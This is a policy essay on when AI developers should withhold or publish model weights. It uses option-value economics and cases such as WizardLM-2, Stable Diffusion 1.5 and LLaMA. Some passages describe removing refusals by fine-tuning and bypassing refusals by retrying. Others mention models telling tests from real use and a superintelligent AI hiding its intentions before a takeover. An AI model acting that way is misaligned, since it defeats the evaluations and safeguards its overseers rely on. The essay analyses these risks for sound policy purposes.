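# Irreversibility and option value in the case for withholding model weights

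## The decision and the argument for waiting

A developer that has finished training an AI model has to decide who may use it and in what form. The hardest part of that decision is whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that the model uses to turn a user's input into an output. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, but it cannot get them back once they are published. People who favour delay base their argument on this asymmetry. Their critics mostly answer that somebody else will publish a comparable model within months, so a delay achieves very little. Who is right varies from model to model, because it depends on how much a release would change, how soon rivals will catch up and what the developer could find out in the meantime.

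### What a stranger gets

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are a file, sometimes a very large one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to the trade news site Forkast. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some published models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device.

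A stranger with the file and a machine to run it on can do nearly everything with the finished model that its developer can. They can use it without the developer seeing their prompts, pass copies on, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. A clinic might fine-tune it to write better medical notes, and someone else might do so to stop it refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the stranger pays only for the download and the computing.

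Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold details of how they trained it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This is why "open-weight" and "open source" are different terms. The missing information also limits what others gain from a release. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people who hold the weights can use the model but cannot improve on it, so they do not become rival laboratories. That is a little too strong, since fine-tuning does improve a model for a chosen purpose, but someone who downloads a model is still far from being able to build its successor.

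With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers and get replies, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model overnight or close an account. Users do not always welcome this control. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as a benefit of open weights that no provider can alter or retire a model people are using. The permanence of a release worries people, but it also gives a hospital or a research group a reason to want one.

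### More than two settings

*Beyond Release* (2025) describes a gradient of access between open and closed models, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed that public debate tends to present a false dichotomy. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may use for any purpose. Four settings are enough for a decision about timing.

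| Setting | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Move to any other setting |
| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's servers | Limit, change or end the access; publish later |
| Selected recipients | Use the model, or hold a copy, on agreed terms | Add recipients or publish later; end hosted use, but not recall copies with any certainty |
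| Public weights | Download, run, modify and pass on the model | Publish newer versions; nothing about copies already made |

Withholding means only that the developer does not publish the weights. A withheld model seldom goes unused, and it may have millions of users through hosted access. Staged release means moving down the table in steps. One form is the defender-first window, in which selected defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, get the model before the public does. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares such a window with controlled access and with two kinds of immediate open release, one with default safeguards and one with hardly any.

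Access in the row for selected recipients may not stay limited to them if they hold actual copies of the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as a demonstration that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce, so weights meant for some may in effect be available to all.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, has written a policy for choosing among these settings. It posted the policy on 3 December 2026 and had removed it from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on copies users had saved. Under the policy, DeepSeek tests any model it means to publish without the safeguards that run on its servers, because publishing the weights does not include them. It then compares the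 model with existing ones in four risk areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control.

If a model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model, DeepSeek releases it after routine evaluation. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model but trails the frontier needs a further risk analysis. DeepSeek would also consider a staged release for such a model and require its ethics committee's approval, as 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. If the model reaches the frontier in some area of risk, DeepSeek withholds the weights unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety. The scrutiny thus depends on what the public can already download, and DeepSeek sees little reason to wait when a better model is already available.

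### The argument, premise by premise

The case for waiting runs as follows.

1. Nobody can undo the publication of weights.
2. A developer can undo a decision to withhold them, by publishing on any later day.
3. Nobody knows today how much harm and how much good the release would do.
4. Some of that uncertainty will clear with time, and early enough to affect the decision.
5. So waiting has a value that a plain comparison of expected benefit and harm leaves out.

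*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* makes a plain comparison of harm and benefit for models that could seriously increase the risk of pandemics before the world has built defences against them. It puts the expected damage from publishing such a model at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. To offset that, open weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% more than the same model would with its weights withheld, and the author doubts that they would.

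If those rough figures are right, they settle whether to publish under present conditions, but they leave out the value of being able to publish in two years, once the defences exist. That omission hardly affects today's decision in this example, because the comparison already comes out against release. It matters a great deal when the comparison slightly favours release, because a developer that looks only at expected benefit and harm will then publish at once, which may be a mistake.

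The developer has what economists call a real option, the ability but not the obligation to take a hard-to-reverse step later, when more is known. A homeowner deciding whether to fell an old oak has one too. Felling the tree would bring in light that is worth $1,000 to her. But in spring the town will decide whether to build a road behind her garden. If it does, she will miss the tree as a screen, and having felled it will leave her $800 worse off overall. She thinks there is an even chance of a road. Felling today is therefore worth half of $1,000 minus half of $800, or $100 on average, which makes it the better choice if the only alternative is never felling the tree. But she can also wait for the town's decision and fell the tree only if there is no road. Waiting is worth half of $1,000, less perhaps $50 for one more dark winter, or $450 on average.

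The example also shows three ways the case for waiting could fail. The town might never decide, so she would learn nothing by waiting. A storm might be likely to bring the tree down before spring whatever she does. Or the kitchen might be so dark that another winter costs her more than $400, in which case it would be better to fell the tree today. The main objections to withholding model weights follow the same three patterns.

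### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relied on it in July 2025 when he delayed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2025). Altman had a delay to justify, so his agreement is weak evidence by itself. Kapoor and colleagues had no such motive. They credit open models with wider innovation, better science and less concentrated markets, and they found that existing research was insufficient to determine how much misuse risk these models add beyond closed models and older technology. They still write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) likewise concluded that developers who publish weights cannot rescind access to them.

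Premise 2 is weaker. A developer can reverse a decision to withhold only while it still controls the weights, and thieves may take them first. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Publishing the model later also cannot undo the delay for people who would have used it in the meantime.

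"Others will publish anyway" is also an objection to premise 2. A developer that withholds its model can still choose to release it later, but it wanted to preserve a public without access to this capability, and no single company can guarantee that. The objection also makes premise 1 matter less, since a permanent release adds little once an equally good model is permanently available. Astral Codex Ten describes an industry letter supporting open weights, signed by Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and over a hundred others, and summarises the supporters' argument that bad people will get such models regardless and good people can use them in defence. AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier in cyber capability by only four to seven months lends this argument some support.

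In Commey's more careful version of the argument, withholding delays only people who have no substitute, meaning another model that is good enough for their purpose, however they get it. A state agency may steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or train its own model on a hosted model's answers. A volunteer who maintains software probably can do none of these, so withholding may delay the volunteer longer than the agency. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish, because opportunistic criminals often have no substitute either, and a release would give them almost the whole capability at once.

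There is some evidence that waiting will teach us something, as premise 4 requires. In a comment to the NTIA, OpenAI said it chose hosted access for its early language model GPT-3 because it could broaden that access over time, and that several years of hosted use had taught it about patterns of misuse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends staged release partly as a way to observe how people use and misuse a model before releasing its weights.

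What a developer learns from hosted use and pre-release tests applies only partly to open weights. Hosted users work with the safeguards on and know that the developer may be watching, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do with a private copy and no safeguards. Pre-release tests are also imperfect evidence because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Some knowledge comes only from publishing the weights, because outside researchers who have them can find flaws that the developer missed. A developer that cites premise 4 should be able to say what it expects to learn by waiting, and how.

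Astral Codex Ten argues that society should learn from use instead. The post is about banning open weights, not one company's release decision, but the reasoning also applies here. It argues that an AI that makes an anthrax attack twice as effective will arrive before one that makes it a thousand times as effective. Governments will clamp down after the first deaths, so on this view there is no need to act in advance. A clampdown would stop the next release, but copies of the models already released would remain. The plan therefore depends on danger rising in small steps, so that the model behind the first disaster is still fairly weak. Astral Codex Ten concedes that progress may be too fast, and attacks too rare, for the warning to come in time.

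The objection that waiting has large downsides doesn't refute any of the four premises. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes this objection forcefully, warning that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create a "digital feudalism". One can accept that and still accept statement 5, which is only that waiting has some value. Whether a developer should wait depends on whether that value outweighs the downsides, which the premises don't address, and advocates of delay often skip this comparison.

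Premise 3 gets the least attention, but it marks out where the argument applies at all. If a developer knows that a model is harmless, it has no reason to hold the model back. If it knows that the model would be disastrous for as long as anyone used it, it should never publish, and talk of keeping options open adds nothing. The argument is for the cases in between, and there a developer or a regulator has to work through these questions:

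1. What would the release make permanent, and what could the developer still change afterwards?
2. How much is it worth to wait, given what the developer might learn?
3. How soon will someone else publish a comparable model?
4. How fast does the value of waiting shrink as that day approaches and the model itself ages?
5. What does waiting cost, and does it hold up attackers or defenders?
6. What is the delay for, and which finding or date ends it?

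## Establish what a release makes permanent

People who call a release irreversible may mean any of four things:

- Copies of the weights will go on existing.
- The developer has lost its means of controlling how people use the model.
- Nobody can repair the harm that the model does.
- The release commits the developer, or a government, to a policy on later models.

After a release, copies of the weights persist and the controls on the model are lost, at least when many people want the model. Whether anyone can repair the harm depends more on the kind of harm than on how the developer released the model. A release does little to constrain later policy.

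### Copies

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. One copy, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still online in July 2026 and showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Another company had begun hosting the model just before Microsoft withdrew it, and OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reported the kind of test that Microsoft had missed. If the results had been terrible, Microsoft could have done nothing about the copies.

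Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, has a similar history. Runway ML removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. A Stanford researcher had called for withdrawing models that could still produce images of child abuse, but Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In August 2026 a mirror of the deleted repository was still publicly available at flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Another archive, ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to a file with the same hash as the original, so the two files are identical.

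Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, its 2023 language model, without ever having published them. It began giving them to researchers it approved case by case, and the following month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that several torrents then made the model easy to get. Torrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, without a central server. In *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta's agents asked GitHub to take down a repository that they alleged helped people download the model. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 linked repositories, but it had no power over the torrents.

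Announcing a model's removal can prompt people to make more copies of it. When the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on image models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

All of these were models that people wanted, and journalists are more likely to write about those. An obscure model might well vanish if its developer deleted it quickly. But a leading model can attract attention very fast. Kimi K3 collected more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face within thirty minutes, according to the site's chief executive, quoted by 张 (2026) in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*. A developer that changed its mind about such a release would have only minutes to withdraw it before copies spread. Microsoft took a few hours, which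 was already too long.

### Controls

AISI's July 2026 study of cyber capability lists what a developer can do with a closed model but permanently gives up with an open one: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

Suppose a user of a hosted model finds a way to get help breaking into a hospital's network. The developer may notice the requests and close the account. It can then change its filters to block the same trick, and switch the model off if the trick keeps working. Any of these steps may fail, but each gives the developer another chance to limit the damage. If the user has downloaded the weights instead, the developer will probably never learn what happened, and could do nothing to that copy if it did.

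A hosted model can be withdrawn very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Harvard Law Review blog observed that the government had in effect withdrawn a technology globally with a secret letter. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that, as Lawfare points out, any business can run on its own hardware. A letter to Z.ai a week later could not have withdrawn that model globally. Anthropic's customers also lost access to models they were using legitimately, which is a point in favour of open weights.

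The developer of an open model can still train it to refuse harmful requests before publishing it. But this learned refusal is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing. AISI reports that this is often easy. By contrast, users cannot change a filter that runs on the developer's server. Retraining is not always necessary to get past refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a small number of times.

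*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without the guardrails appeared after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the open-weight model that Altman had delayed. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, according to a study cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

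Built-in refusals stop the many people who use a model unmodified and give up easily. A developer should judge the risk from more determined users as though the model had no refusals. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss when it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, tested the result, and concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available.

Companies that host an open model take over some of the developer's controls. 张 lists six inference platforms outside China that supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release, including Together AI and DigitalOcean. A host can monitor its own customers and close their accounts. But a customer banned by one host can switch to a less careful one, or rent machines and run the model privately.

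### What the law can still reach

Licences, takedown requests and export rules work on people and companies that the authorities can find. A fraudster will ignore a licence that a bank would obey. Meta's licence for its later Llama models prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues note allegations that Chinese military users ignored the ban. Microsoft had even less legal control over WizardLM-2, because its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone redistribute the files and does not let the licensor revoke that permission.

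Takedown requests are useful even when copies survive, because they can remove a model from the sites where a casual user would look first. Anybody browsing Hugging Face could come across the original Stable Diffusion repository until Runway took it down. If much of the misuse comes from people who put in little effort, making them search harder prevents some of it. Takedowns do much less against a group that knows what it wants and has already saved the file.

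*The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the Biden administration's framework for controlling exports of model weights covered models above a certain amount of training computation but exempted any whose weights were already "published". The exemption follows US export law's general approach to public information, but it also means that a developer could take its weights outside the rule by publishing them. Just Security predicts that the framework's controls on open models would be porous and would hinder innovation. Khawam is more hopeful and argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Once weights are public, they are no longer a chokepoint, which leaves things that people can't copy for free, such as chips and hosting.

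### Harm

A burglary that a model helped with may be reparable if the insurer pays and the owner changes the locks, but a death is irreparable, and so is the circulation of an abusive image that thousands of people have saved. Such harm is just as irreparable when the criminal used a hosted model. It is therefore a reason for care with every form of access, and cannot by itself show that publishing weights is worse than hosting.

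Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer stop misuse after discovering it. Suppose that criminals use a model to do $10 million of damage a month and have no other model as good. The developer discovers this after three months, and defenders need 24 months from the release to make the attack useless. If the model is hosted, the developer blocks the misuse and the damage stops at $30 million. If the weights are public, the damage continues until it reaches $240 million. Permanence adds $210 million, since the first $30 million would have happened either way. If defenders need only four months, permanence adds $10 million.

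To judge how much irreversibility matters in a given case, a developer should ask how long the harm would continue after it is discovered and before a defence is in place. Fraud or hacking could cause a long series of separate losses in that time, and a developer that hosts the model might prevent most of them. For a single catastrophic attack, being able to withdraw the model afterwards is much less useful, since the worst has already happened. Monitoring and access controls might still matter a great deal, because they give the developer some chance of stopping the attack during planning.

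### Hardware, cost and age

Having a copy of a model does not mean being able to run it. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, for Kimi K3. Few people have that many, but according to the cloud company Hyperstack, the recommendation is about efficiency, because larger groups of closely connected chips serve the model better. Northflank (2026), another cloud company, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum.

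The practical minimum is far below 64. On the day of the release, AMD (2026) described running the model on one machine with eight of its chips, and estimated that more than a quarter of their memory would be left free. A user on the discussion page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository reported running it on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, which produced about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for one request and about 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests. This would be slow for a business with many customers but acceptable to one patient person. The headline of 张's article gives the lowest entry cost as 2 million, presumably yuan, or a few hundred thousand dollars.

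The hardware requirement therefore excludes someone with only a laptop, but not a criminal group that can rent a few servers or open an account with a hosting provider. People without the hardware can still save Kimi K3, whose 1.56 terabytes fit on an ordinary external hard drive, and wait for the machines to get cheaper.

A published model becomes more dangerous over time as the cost of running it falls, even though its weights never change. Chips improve and programmers find more efficient ways to run the same weights, so people who could not afford to use the model last year can do so this year. Those who could already afford it can make more attempts, which matters in hacking because one success is enough, even after fifty failures.

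AISI compared the cost of two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. On a longer simulated attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so $1,000 would buy 11 runs with Opus 4.5 or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far in those attacks, but cheap repetition can make up for some lack of skill. AISI used advertised prices, which may differ from the real cost of running the models. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try special techniques to improve their performance. People who have the weights can keep looking for such techniques for years.

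Obsolescence offsets some of this, but less than one might expect, because a better model makes an old one less attractive without making it less capable. ZXC172 describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations behind and keeps it mainly for testing old software. Artists have little reason to prefer it to a newer generator, but it can still produce the same abusive images it could in 2022. If people abandon it for a better open-weight model, the original release matters less, but the public is no safer because the danger now comes from the newer model.

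Better defences, by contrast, work against every copy, including copies nobody knows about. Once a program's maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, a model that can exploit the flaw is no use against those users. This is why AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. But not everyone installs fixes, and some equipment never receives any. Biological defences are also likely to take longer. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would need the companies that make it to cooperate. A developer that relies on improving defences should therefore name the defence and say who will put it in place.

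### Later models

Publishing one model does not oblige anyone to publish the next. DeepSeek, for instance, would withhold a sufficiently dangerous model under its new policy. Governments can also restrict future releases, although the First Amendment may be an obstacle in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

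A release can still make the next one easier to justify. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models, and DeepSeek likewise compares a new model with those already public. Each comparison is sensible on its own, but Petropoulos and colleagues object that this kind of standard is a moving target. If ten releases in a row are each 10% more dangerous than the best public model at the time, the last will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the best model before the first release, even though each developer took only a small step. A developer can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit on danger, though it would then have to withhold some models even when equivalent ones are already public.

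Releases may also turn opinion against openness. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that one serious misuse could end it altogether. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, more or less counts on such a reaction. In the August 2026 post, Alexander argues for leaving restrictions until after the first serious harm, because the public hates to prepare for a disaster and overreacts after the first sign of one. On this view, campaigning for an early ban on open weights would use up a great deal of goodwill and fail anyway. Alexander makes an exception for dangers whose first sign would come too late, including a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

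The plan is most persuasive for hacking. Criminals attack computers every day, so a more capable model would soon leave visible victims. The losses would be mostly financial, though they could run to billions of dollars, and Alexander expects governments to act long before the internet collapsed. But the models that caused the harm would stay in circulation after a ban, as would any released while legislators debated it. If the danger of the best public model doubled every three months and a ban took nine months to pass, the public would be left with models eight times as dangerous as the one that prompted the ban. A ban in one country also wouldn't stop developers in another. The plan works if the models already released are weak enough to tolerate, and for hacking they may be, since defences would keep improving.

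Biological attacks are harder to fit in because nobody may attempt one between a twofold and a thousandfold increase in their effectiveness. Alexander concedes this, while pointing out that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero and that familiar agents such as anthrax do not scale well.

Some invented but not absurd numbers show how much that concession matters. Going from AI that makes an attack twice as effective to AI that makes it a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each takes three months, the total is 27 months. If serious attempts occur at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in that period is 1 − e^(−2.25/5), or 36%. In the other 64% of cases, no attempt gives warning before the thousandfold model arrives. When one does, half the time it comes more than a year into the period, when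 AI already makes an attack over 32 times as effective.

Alexander answers that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that the hacking alone will probably get people's attention. If attempts came once a year instead of once every five years, the chance of a warning would rise to 89%, though an attempt would still have to succeed well enough for people to notice, and investigators would have to discover that AI had helped. He may well be right about hacking, and a ban that governments passed in response would also keep later models with biological skills off the internet.

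Both answers assume that capability grows in fairly even steps, which AISI's results give some reason to doubt. In April 2026, it saw two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, though it does not claim to know whether open models will repeat them. If biological capability jumped in the same way, the first model found to have dangerous skills could already be far too dangerous to leave in circulation. A developer therefore has much less reason to rely on society's reaction for a model with serious biological skills than for one that is only good at hacking.

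## Calculate what waiting is worth

A developer that is unsure about a model can publish it now on its best guess, or wait and hope to learn more. To choose, it has to work out how much the chance to learn is worth. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests developed a way to calculate this.

### Forests and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if nobody could restore it and nobody yet knew what it would be worth untouched. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners commonly replace each uncertain benefit with its average and pick the plan with the highest total. Henry showed that planners who do this take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

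The reasoning about the homeowner's oak can be stated generally. If A is the uncertain value of clearing a forest and B is the uncertain value of keeping it, a planner who has to choose in advance can expect max(E[A], E[B]), the better of the two averages. A planner who can choose after learning the values can expect E[max(A, B)], the average of the better choice in each case. The second amount is never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever the right choice depends on what the planner learns.

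In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) work through a partly hypothetical example. A wild relative of corn grows in a remote part of Mexico, and breeders might use it to create corn that grows back every year. They gave preservation a one-in-four chance of paying off. Its expected future benefit was $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for developing the land. Even so, they calculated an option value of $0.328 billion, because research might show that preserving the plant was worth more than developing the land. Immediate development therefore makes sense only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by at least $0.328 billion.

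Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) shows the same pattern in business with the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $300 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money. A firm that builds today gives up the option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), count that loss as part of the cost of building. If the factory cost less than $642, though, the firm should build at once, because the year's lost revenue would outweigh the value of being able to avoid a mistake.

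These results are simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can develop land gradually. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the preference for waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later. Publishing weights is close to all or nothing, so the simple results fit it better than they fit clearing a forest, which a builder can do an acre at a time.

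### A model that is probably safe

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer already offers hosted access to a model and is considering whether to publish the weights. Gains and losses are measured over two periods, relative to hosted access alone, which counts as zero. Public weights bring a benefit of 10 per period if the model is safe and a net loss of 30 per period if it is dangerous. The developer thinks the chance of danger is 20%, and it will learn the truth at the end of period one whether or not it has published.

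| Choice | If safe (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release in period two | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 2 × (8 − 6) = 4, so a developer that only asked whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm would publish today. But waiting is worth twice as much. By waiting, the developer gives up a benefit of 10 if the model is safe, or 8 on average, and avoids a loss of 60 if the model is dangerous, or 12 on average. The difference between these averages, 4, is how much more waiting is worth than releasing now.

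This result depends on the release being permanent. A developer that can actually withdraw a release should often try it rather than wait. If the developer here could recall the weights, it could publish today and withdraw a dangerous model after one period. That would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10, more than waiting.

The result also depends heavily on the probability of danger, p. Releasing now is worth 20 − 80p, and waiting to learn the truth is worth 10 − 10p. These are equal when p is one in seven, or about 14%. Below that, the developer should publish at once. Above 25%, immediate release has a negative expected value, so even a plain comparison of benefit and harm counts against it. Considering option value therefore prevents premature release only when p is between 14% and 25%.

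When the chance of danger is above 25%, calculating the value of waiting helps prevent a different mistake, concluding that the model should stay closed for good. At a 50% chance of danger, releasing now would lose 20 on average, and never releasing is worth 0. Waiting to find out is worth 5, because half the time the model will prove safe and the developer can publish it. People usually cite option value as a reason to withhold a model, but it is equally a reason not to withhold it permanently.

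### Two quantities with the same name

Environmental economists and investment economists define option value differently, and for this example they get 6 and 4, respectively. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two definitions are related.

In the environmental tradition, quasi-option value is what learning adds once the developer has decided to wait. Waiting is worth 8 with learning and 2 without it, so the quasi-option value is 6. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better off the developer is for being able to wait and learn. The developer gets 8 with that ability. Without it, the developer would have to choose between releasing now and never releasing, and the better of those is worth 4. The option value is therefore 8 − 4 = 4.

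The gap arises because a delayed release has some value even if the developer learns nothing. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), an earlier version of the article, calls this the simple option value. Here it is 2, the expected benefit of publishing in period two on today's beliefs. The rule for acting now is:

release now only if NPV > QOV + SOV

Net present value (NPV) is the value of releasing now compared with never releasing. QOV is the quasi-option value and SOV is the simple option value. In the example, the NPV of 4 is less than the sum of QOV and SOV (6 + 2), so the developer should wait. If the developer uses Dixit and Pindyck's option value instead, it should wait when that value is above zero.

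Mixing up the two can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the chance of danger is only 10%. Releasing now is then worth 12 and waiting is worth 9, so the developer should publish, even though the quasi-option value is 3. Waiting does have option value in this model, but that doesn't mean the developer should wait. The opposite mistake is possible at a 16% chance of danger, where releasing now is worth 7.2 and the quasi-option value is only 4.8. Comparing just those two numbers would favor publishing, but adding the simple option value of 3.6 brings the value of waiting to 8.4, which makes waiting better.

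Traeger considers Dixit and Pindyck's version the more straightforward decision rule and the environmental version more informative about the trade-offs. The environmental version is probably more useful for model weights, because it requires the developer to state how much of the case for delay comes from learning.

None of this helps much if the estimates of benefit and harm are poor. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes work by Bulte and colleagues on Costa Rican forests, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as the forest's worth to the rest of the world. The same is true of the example. If the loss from a dangerous model were 15 per period instead of 30, releasing now would be worth 10 and waiting would still be worth 8. Misestimating the harm by a factor of two, which would be a small error in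 this field, is enough to reverse the decision.

### What the developer has to learn

If the developer learns nothing in period one, waiting is worth 2 and releasing now is worth 4. The release is as irreversible as before and the model is as likely to be dangerous, but waiting only loses a period of benefits. Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify waiting. If ignorance cannot be resolved, the OECD chapter says, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

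Suppose instead that the truth comes out during period one with probability a. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6a, which exceeds 4 if a is more than 1/3. The probability may well be that high if the developer has planned a serious study, but it probably isn't if the developer is merely letting time pass.

The information must also be able to change what the developer does. In period two, publishing is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger, p, is below 25%, because 10 − 40p is then positive. The developer starts with an estimate of 20%. If a finding raises that to 23%, the developer would still publish, so it gains nothing from having waited for the finding. Similarly, if a company has promised its investors a release in March and no test result would make it cancel, even excellent tests in February add nothing to the value of waiting.

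Real tests make mistakes in both directions. Let s be the share of dangerous models that a test catches and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. If the developer publishes only a model that passes, it gets the benefit of 10 from safe models that pass and the loss of 30 from dangerous ones that slip through:

0.8 × (1 − f) × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − s) × 30 = 2 + 6s − 8f

A developer can always ignore a bad test and publish in period two regardless, so waiting is never worth less than 2.

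| Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged | Quasi-option value | Worth of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6 | 8 | Wait |
| 80% | 10% | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| 50% | 20% | 1.4 | 3.4 | Release now |
| 30% | 25% | 0 | 2 | Release now |

The test that catches 80% of dangerous models easily justifies the delay, even though a model that passes it still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. The test that catches half of them would change the developer's decision when it flags a model as dangerous, but it would do so too rarely and too unreliably to justify the delay. The last test is so weak that the developer should ignore its result.

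Each percentage point of false alarms reduces the value of waiting more than a percentage point of missed dangers does, because safe models are four times as common in the example. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a test has to catch more than 60% of dangerous models to be worth waiting for. Bengio and colleagues' report gives reason to fear that some models behave well only when they recognise a test. If so, s may be lower than the developer believes.

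Finally, the information has to arrive even if the developer doesn't release the weights. Fisher and Hanemann assume this for their forest, because people learn about a wild plant by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. Similarly, testers can train away a model's refusals and find out in private whether it can break into a well-defended network, but private testing can't show whether thousands of petty criminals would bother to use it. If that is the developer's main uncertainty, it may wait a year without learning the answer.

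A developer that withholds its weights might still learn by watching how people use a similarly capable model that another company has already published. But the company that publishes first bears the risk while its rivals share the knowledge, so every company may wait for another to go first.

### Risk aversion and precaution

All the figures so far are plain averages. A loss of 30 counts three times as much as a gain of 10, and neither the developer nor the homeowner with the oak tree is assumed to dislike risk. Fisher and Hanemann point out that their results also do not depend on risk aversion.

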